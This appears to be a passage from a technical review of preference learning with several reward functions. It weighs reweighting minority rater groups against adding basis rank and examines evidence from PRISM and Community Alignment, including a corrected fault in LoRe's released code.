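Neither preference-learning study compares reweighting groups with adding rank, but a developer can make that comparison on their own data. The test uses a tolerance τ, set in advance, and the excess error from the section on worst-group error. Excess error compares each group with a benchmark that stays the same at every rank.

1. Fit the basis to the pooled comparisons at the current K. If every group's held-out excess error is at most τ, stop.
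2. Refit at the same K, moving weight towards the group with the largest excess error until that error stops falling. If it is now at most τ, the basis had enough functions but the wrong ones. Keep K, and use the smallest change in weights that meets the tolerance.
3. If the largest excess error is still above τ, add a function and return to the first step.

In the worked example without noise, a tolerance between 0.8 and 4 leads to reweighting at rank 2, because the pooled fit fails and the compromise passes. A tolerance below 0.8 leads to rank 3. Whether this minority needs more rank therefore depends on how much error the developer will accept.

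Before the third step, the developer should also check the group's training error. Reweighting may lower the training error well below τ but leave the held-out error above it. In that case, the basis can express the group's preferences, but the group has supplied too few comparisons to estimate them, and adding another function to the basis would make the estimates worse.

Reweighting can greatly reduce the rank needed to represent a small group when the majority has many weak preferences. In the earlier illustration, where the majority's j-th direction has strength 1/j, pooled fitting needed about 20 functions to reach the direction of a 5% group. Giving that group's comparisons a weight slightly above 3.2 brings its direction into a basis of six. This replaces the majority's sixth direction, of strength 1/6, and raises the average error by about 0.11 compared with the pooled basis of six.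 It also avoids estimating the 14 further weights that a basis of 20 would require.

Adding rank and reweighting also work together. If the developer adds a seventh function but goes back to pooled weights, the new function will fit the majority's seventh direction and the minority will be no better off. So whenever the pooled fit fails at the new rank, the developer has reason to try the reweighted fit again there.

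### Labels and noise

Reweighting needs group labels that match real differences in preferences. The age bands in the section on worst-group error all contain the same share of the minority and have the same second moments, so reweighting them does not change the basis. Adding a third function would remove the minority's error without anyone having to identify the minority, but the bands' errors give the developer little reason to add it.

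Mukherjee and colleagues note that a developer without labels can cluster the raters first, as in MaxMin-RLHF. But a small group's direction is again hard to detect in noisy choices, and reweighting a cluster that is mostly noise would pull the basis towards that noise.

Correct labels don't remove the noise from a small group's data either. Xu and colleagues simulated two groups with 135 and 15 observations. Ordinary PCA, with the groups weighted by size, had a largest regret of 2.85 measured against the true second moments. A penalty of 0.025 lowered this figure to 2.72, but minimising the largest regret in the sample raised it to 4.13. Ordinary PCA with the two groups weighted equally had a largest regret of 4.35.

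If all observations are equally noisy, weighting them unequally makes their average less precise. As a rough guide, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of (Σv)²/Σv² observations, where v is the weight of each observation. Giving equal influence to groups of 135 and 15 reduces the effective sample from 150 to 54. Milder weights reduce it much less. Among 200 raters with a 10% minority, giving minority raters the 2.25 weight from the worked example leaves an effective sample of 180, while equal group weights would leave 72.

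The activity data show the same problem on a smaller scale. Directly minimising the largest regret reduced it by 41.5% on the training data but only 23.3% on held-out people. A penalty of 0.4 reduced it slightly more on held-out people, by 24.9%, and lowered average accuracy less.

A developer can choose the penalty to meet a tolerance on regret instead of fixing it in advance. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the tolerance is achievable with some room to spare, the true largest regret exceeds the tolerance by at most 2Ke, where e is the largest error in any group's estimated second-moment matrix. The smallest group will often determine e. The bound also grows with K, so a developer who adds functions still needs to collect more comparisons from that group.

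## Whether real rater data support more than one dimension

Added rank and reweighting are useful only if real raters differ in ways that a shared basis can express. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by fitting bases of several ranks to human choices and measuring how much each rater's individual weights improved predictions. They found no reliable improvement on either of their two datasets.

### Separating shared and individual weights

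Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits the weights of rater i into two parts:

```
w_i = w̄ + δ_i
```

Rater i's weights are the sum of the shared weights w̄ and an individual deviation δ_i, each with its own ridge penalty. Setting every δ_i to zero leaves a single reward function at any rank, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the individual deviations contribute.

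For Community Alignment, the researchers kept English-language data from raters with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of these raters, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They fitted RBD and LoRe at ranks 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | K = 1 | K = 5 to 20, average |
|---|---|---|
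| Pretrained reward model, no fitting | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| RBD | about 67 | 67.0 |
| LoRe | 63.6 | 60.8 |

RBD was about 3 points better than the pretrained model at every rank. Setting the individual parts to zero changed its accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and seeds, so the whole improvement came from the shared reward function. A developer choosing K by held-out average fit would have no reason to use more than one function.

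LoRe got worse with more functions because it memorised its training data (see the section on held-out average fit). RBD, which uses penalties, predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. LoRe's decline is therefore a reason to penalise a large basis, but it is only weak evidence of how many dimensions raters' preferences have.

RBD's flat curve is also weak evidence about rank. The researchers tuned the penalties once, at K = 8, and used the same values at every rank. In a later fit with 941 raters, the individual reward functions were almost identical to the shared one. If the penalty holds every δ_i near zero, a model with 20 functions makes nearly the same predictions as a model with one, so the curve has to be flat.

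A better test is to weaken the penalty. Individual weights made no measurable difference at any of the nine strengths tried, including no penalty at all. Without a penalty, the difference was 0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Individual weights also didn't help the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of data per rater doesn't easily explain the result.

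On PRISM, with a basis of eight functions, the shared reward function again beat the pretrained model (63.3% against 59.0%). But a reward function fitted to a given rater did no better for that rater than one fitted to another rater chosen at random. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that predictions on PRISM improved as the basis grew to about six functions, but GPT-4o made the judgments in their test.

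The way a model is fitted can matter more than its rank. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a single direction to the same PRISM embeddings by logistic regression, which predicted only 57.6% of choices. RBD's shared function, also a single direction in those embeddings, did 5.7 percentage points better. When a larger basis beats a single reward function, a developer should therefore check that the single function was fitted equally well.

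### Adapting to new raters

A basis can also help with people who weren't in the training data. To test this, the researchers fitted RBD to 140 of the Community Alignment raters, froze the basis and the shared weights, and learned only δ_i for each of the other 60. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

| Pairs from each new rater | Shared function only | With individual weights | Difference in points |
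|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Individual weights never helped with real raters, although they did help with Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters, who strongly disagreed with one another, after ten comparisons. The shared function worked as well for new raters as for those in the training data, beating the pretrained model by 2.9 points.

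A strong enough penalty would have avoided most of the loss with 5 and 10 pairs by keeping the weights at the population average, so those losses don't show that individual preferences are absent. The lack of any gain from 50 pairs is more informative, but its interpretation depends on what the frozen basis contained. If the penalty kept individual weights near zero during training, the data had little influence on the functions beyond the shared one, and those functions may have stayed close to their random starting values. A new rater's weights could then capture little of that rater's preferences, even if those preferences were distinctive.

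### The fault in LoRe's released code

These results contradict LoRe's 2025 results on PRISM, where it predicted 71% of choices for both known and new raters, compared with 62.5% overall for a single reward function. LoRe's results were the strongest published evidence that a basis of several functions helps with real raters.

The released code contained the formatting fault described in the section on held-out average fit, which let a model identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, LoRe predicted held-out choices no better than the pretrained model. They also removed 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. The released code had embedded the missing answers as an empty pair of brackets.

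A second fault in the code affected LoRe's optional penalty, which discourages a basis from moving away from the pretrained model's reward direction. The code loaded the model without its scoring layer and used a column from an internal layer as the reward direction. The researchers corrected this, then switched the penalty off in their comparison, which was the setting most favourable to LoRe.

They report that, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the formatting fault accounts for the higher published accuracies. It is hard to say how much the fault raised each score. A single reward function can detect the punctuation, so its score should have risen too, yet it was only 62.5%. The published lead therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount, and it shouldn't count as evidence for a higher rank until someone repeats the comparison on clean data. Developers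 who chose a rank using the faulty data also need to choose it again.

The researchers re-examined only PRISM and Community Alignment. LoRe's 2025 results also cover 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 comparisons from each known rater, LoRe predicted 66.5% of choices and a single reward function predicted 63.7%. This is modest evidence, from few people, that several reward functions can help with real raters. Nobody seems to have checked whether a better-fitted single function would match LoRe.

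### Could the method have found individual preferences?

Finding no benefit means little if the method can't detect individual preferences that do exist. Eldagla and colleagues therefore ran two tests with preferences they had planted.

The first test used the 60 simulated raters from the background section. Each rater liked some of ten features, such as diversity, and disliked others. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two raters made opposite choices. On one split of the data, a single reward function predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a rater's own function predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a rater's own function was 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. On the real datasets, this difference was about zero.

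The simulation shows that RBD can find strong disagreement, but it is a poor test of whether RBD can find a small group's separate dimension. A single function can only make raters agree or disagree along one line, yet RBD already reached 89% accuracy with one, so most of the simulated disagreement was one-dimensional. Accuracy levelled off by K = 4. Even in this favourable setting, RBD matched only about half of the raters to their own planted preferences.

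The second test used PRISM's real answers. The researchers chose a direction in the embeddings, removed the existing preference along it, and planted a new one by dividing the raters into two groups with opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. A single reward function for everyone reached 57%. Fifteen pairs can be enough to recover an individual preference if it is strong and many raters provide information about it.

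The planted preference was very strong. Even at the lowest non-zero strength reported, it was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, the difference in each coordinate would be 1/64 of the total length, and the planted preference would be 32 times that size. This ratio is only illustrative, because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, but a preference for slightly more formal answers would probably be much weaker than the planted one.

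Every rater in the PRISM test also had a preference along the planted direction, so all of their comparisons helped to locate it. If a direction matters only to a minority of raters, only their comparisons can locate it, and neither test included such a direction.

### Differences in scale

Raters can differ without needing more reward functions. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with one reward function fitted to PRISM and adjusts it to each rater's use of the 100-point scale:

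```
score given by rater i = α_i · r(x, y) + β_i + noise
```

The slope α_i is larger for raters who spread their scores widely, and the offset β_i is larger for those who score everything highly. Raj estimates both for 1,394 raters and shrinks them towards the population average, which lowers the typical error in predicting a rater's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points.

Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a rater prefers stayed at 68.34%. Little change was possible, because a positive slope preserves the order of two answers and the shrunken slope was negative for only one rater. A basis of rank 1 can represent all these differences.

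A large part of the improvement also came from the offsets. Raj found that adjusting them helped even after he shuffled the reward scores to remove all information from them. Offsets cancel when a rater compares two answers, so they don't affect a model trained on comparisons.

Log loss on comparisons did improve by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. Raj describes these raters as having unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in comparisons, so their slopes must explain the gain. Log loss can show a benefit to some raters that accuracy misses, but this benefit doesn't require a second function.

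Few raters on Community Alignment reversed the shared preferences either. At K = 1, a negative weight reverses every prediction for a rater, and Eldagla and colleagues found negative weights in 13 of 1,000 individual fits. If the real data contain a second dimension, it probably consists of disagreement about particular qualities of an answer, with broad agreement on the rest.

### A minority that prefers paragraphs

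Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a disagreement of this kind in Community Alignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features, on the differences between pairs of answers. A language model then named the features. For each feature, they estimated how strongly it affected each rater's choices, after accounting for length:

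```
P(rater i prefers the first answer) = σ( a + b_i z + c · length difference )
```

Here z is the difference between the two answers on the feature, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The individual slopes b_i follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation measures how much raters disagree. Raters disagreed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, where the standard deviation was 0.42. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

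If the two groups otherwise agree, one function can't represent this pattern, because reversing its sign for the minority would also reverse all their other preferences. The basis then needs a second function for format. This is the best evidence here that modeling real raters requires more than one dimension.

The researchers then gave each rater a personal weight on this one feature. They fitted the general model to the half of raters with the fewest judgments, then adjusted the weight for each of the other raters using 1 to 16 conversations. On held-out conversations, the model's AUC rose by up to 1.1%. (AUC measures how well predicted probabilities separate comparisons that the first answer won from those it lost.) The gain was statistically significant and grew with the number of conversations.

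The gain is small, even though almost one rater in five disagrees with the majority, because the minority's preference is weak on average. If slopes are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.42 with 18% above zero implies an average slope of about −0.38 overall and +0.23 among raters who prefer paragraphs. When two answers differ by one standard deviation in format and are otherwise equal, a typical member of this minority chooses the one with more paragraphs only 56% of the time. Knowing the rater's preference would raise accuracy on such comparisons from 44% to 56% for the minority, and by about 2 points on average across all raters. Most answers also differ in other ways, so the overall gain should be smaller.

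Eldagla and colleagues could easily have missed the format preference. RBD had to find its direction among 4,096 embedding coordinates, while Movva and colleagues had already isolated it and had to estimate only one number per rater. The two studies also used different embeddings and different measures of fit. Their results are compatible if the format preference is real but too weak for RBD to find.

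### Do the answers allow raters to disagree?

Raters can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues argue that PRISM's answers are too similar to do this. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with answers written to express opposing values. The contrasts were traditional versus secular values, and security ("survival" values) versus individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

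Language models' answers rarely covered the same range. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the ordinary way, only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. None of the training methods they tried could learn all four kinds of values well from PRISM's original answers, even though those answers came from 21 models. All the methods improved when the researchers replaced those answers with more varied ones.

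However, the survey probably overstates how much people's lasting values differ, because some of the variation between their scores must be chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned these two contrasts. If the contrasts were equally common, each score is the average of about seven choices, coded as 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone chose at random among the three answers, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

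Movva and colleagues independently found that answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content. The lack of individual structure on PRISM may therefore partly reflect how its answers differ. That can't explain the same result on Community Alignment, whose answers mostly came from the prompt asking for diverse values. Restricting the data to English removed many raters from other countries, but the survey found wide variation within the United States too.

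### What the average could still hide

The simplest explanation for the results on both datasets is that raters mostly want the same things from these answers and otherwise disagree because their ratings are inconsistent. Added functions would then fit only noise, even for the minority. The tests without a penalty and the tests with the most active raters both support this explanation.

Alternatively, some raters may have separate preferences but be too few to affect the average. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones their embedding represents differently, but their results limit how large such an effect could be. If we take two standard deviations above the measured difference as a rough upper limit, individual weights raised average accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points. If nobody else lost accuracy, a group with 10% of the raters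 could have gained up to 3 points, and a group with 5% up to 6.

That limits what the fitted model achieved, but a better-estimated function might have achieved more. In the earlier calculation with 300 effective coefficients, a group of 20 raters needed about 97 comparisons each to estimate a function that predicts 70% of their choices, and 397 each for one that predicts 60%. After the researchers held out 40% of the conversation turns, the median rater had about 135 training pairs. These came from about 45 choices among four answers, so they contain less information than 135 separate comparisons. Even the 70% function would have been hard to estimate from these data, and the 60% function almost impossible.

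Related work suggests that models serve people with unusual opinions less well. *Perspectivist* models predict how individual annotators will label a text, instead of predicting one correct label. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that these models better predict annotators who agree more with others. More training labels from an annotator made no significant difference. This fits the idea that averages hide poor predictions for minorities, but careless annotators also agree less with others, and their choices are hard to predict with any number of basis functions.

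Measuring accuracy separately for each group of raters at each rank would settle the question, but no study of PRISM, Community Alignment or similar data appears to report this. Demographic groups may not be the right ones to use. Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM raters and found only one clear association with how they used the scale, which was gender, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

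The raters who prefer paragraphs would make a better test group. Community Alignment has 941 English-language raters with at least 100 pairs, and Eldagla and colleagues had 66,540 held-out pairs from them. If 18% prefer paragraphs, the group would have about 170 members and 12,000 held-out pairs. A developer could identify its members from the training data alone, then compare held-out accuracy for the group at K = 1 and K = 2. Even if the three pairs from each choice counted as one comparison, the standard error of the group's accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points, and the estimated difference between two similar models would be more precise.
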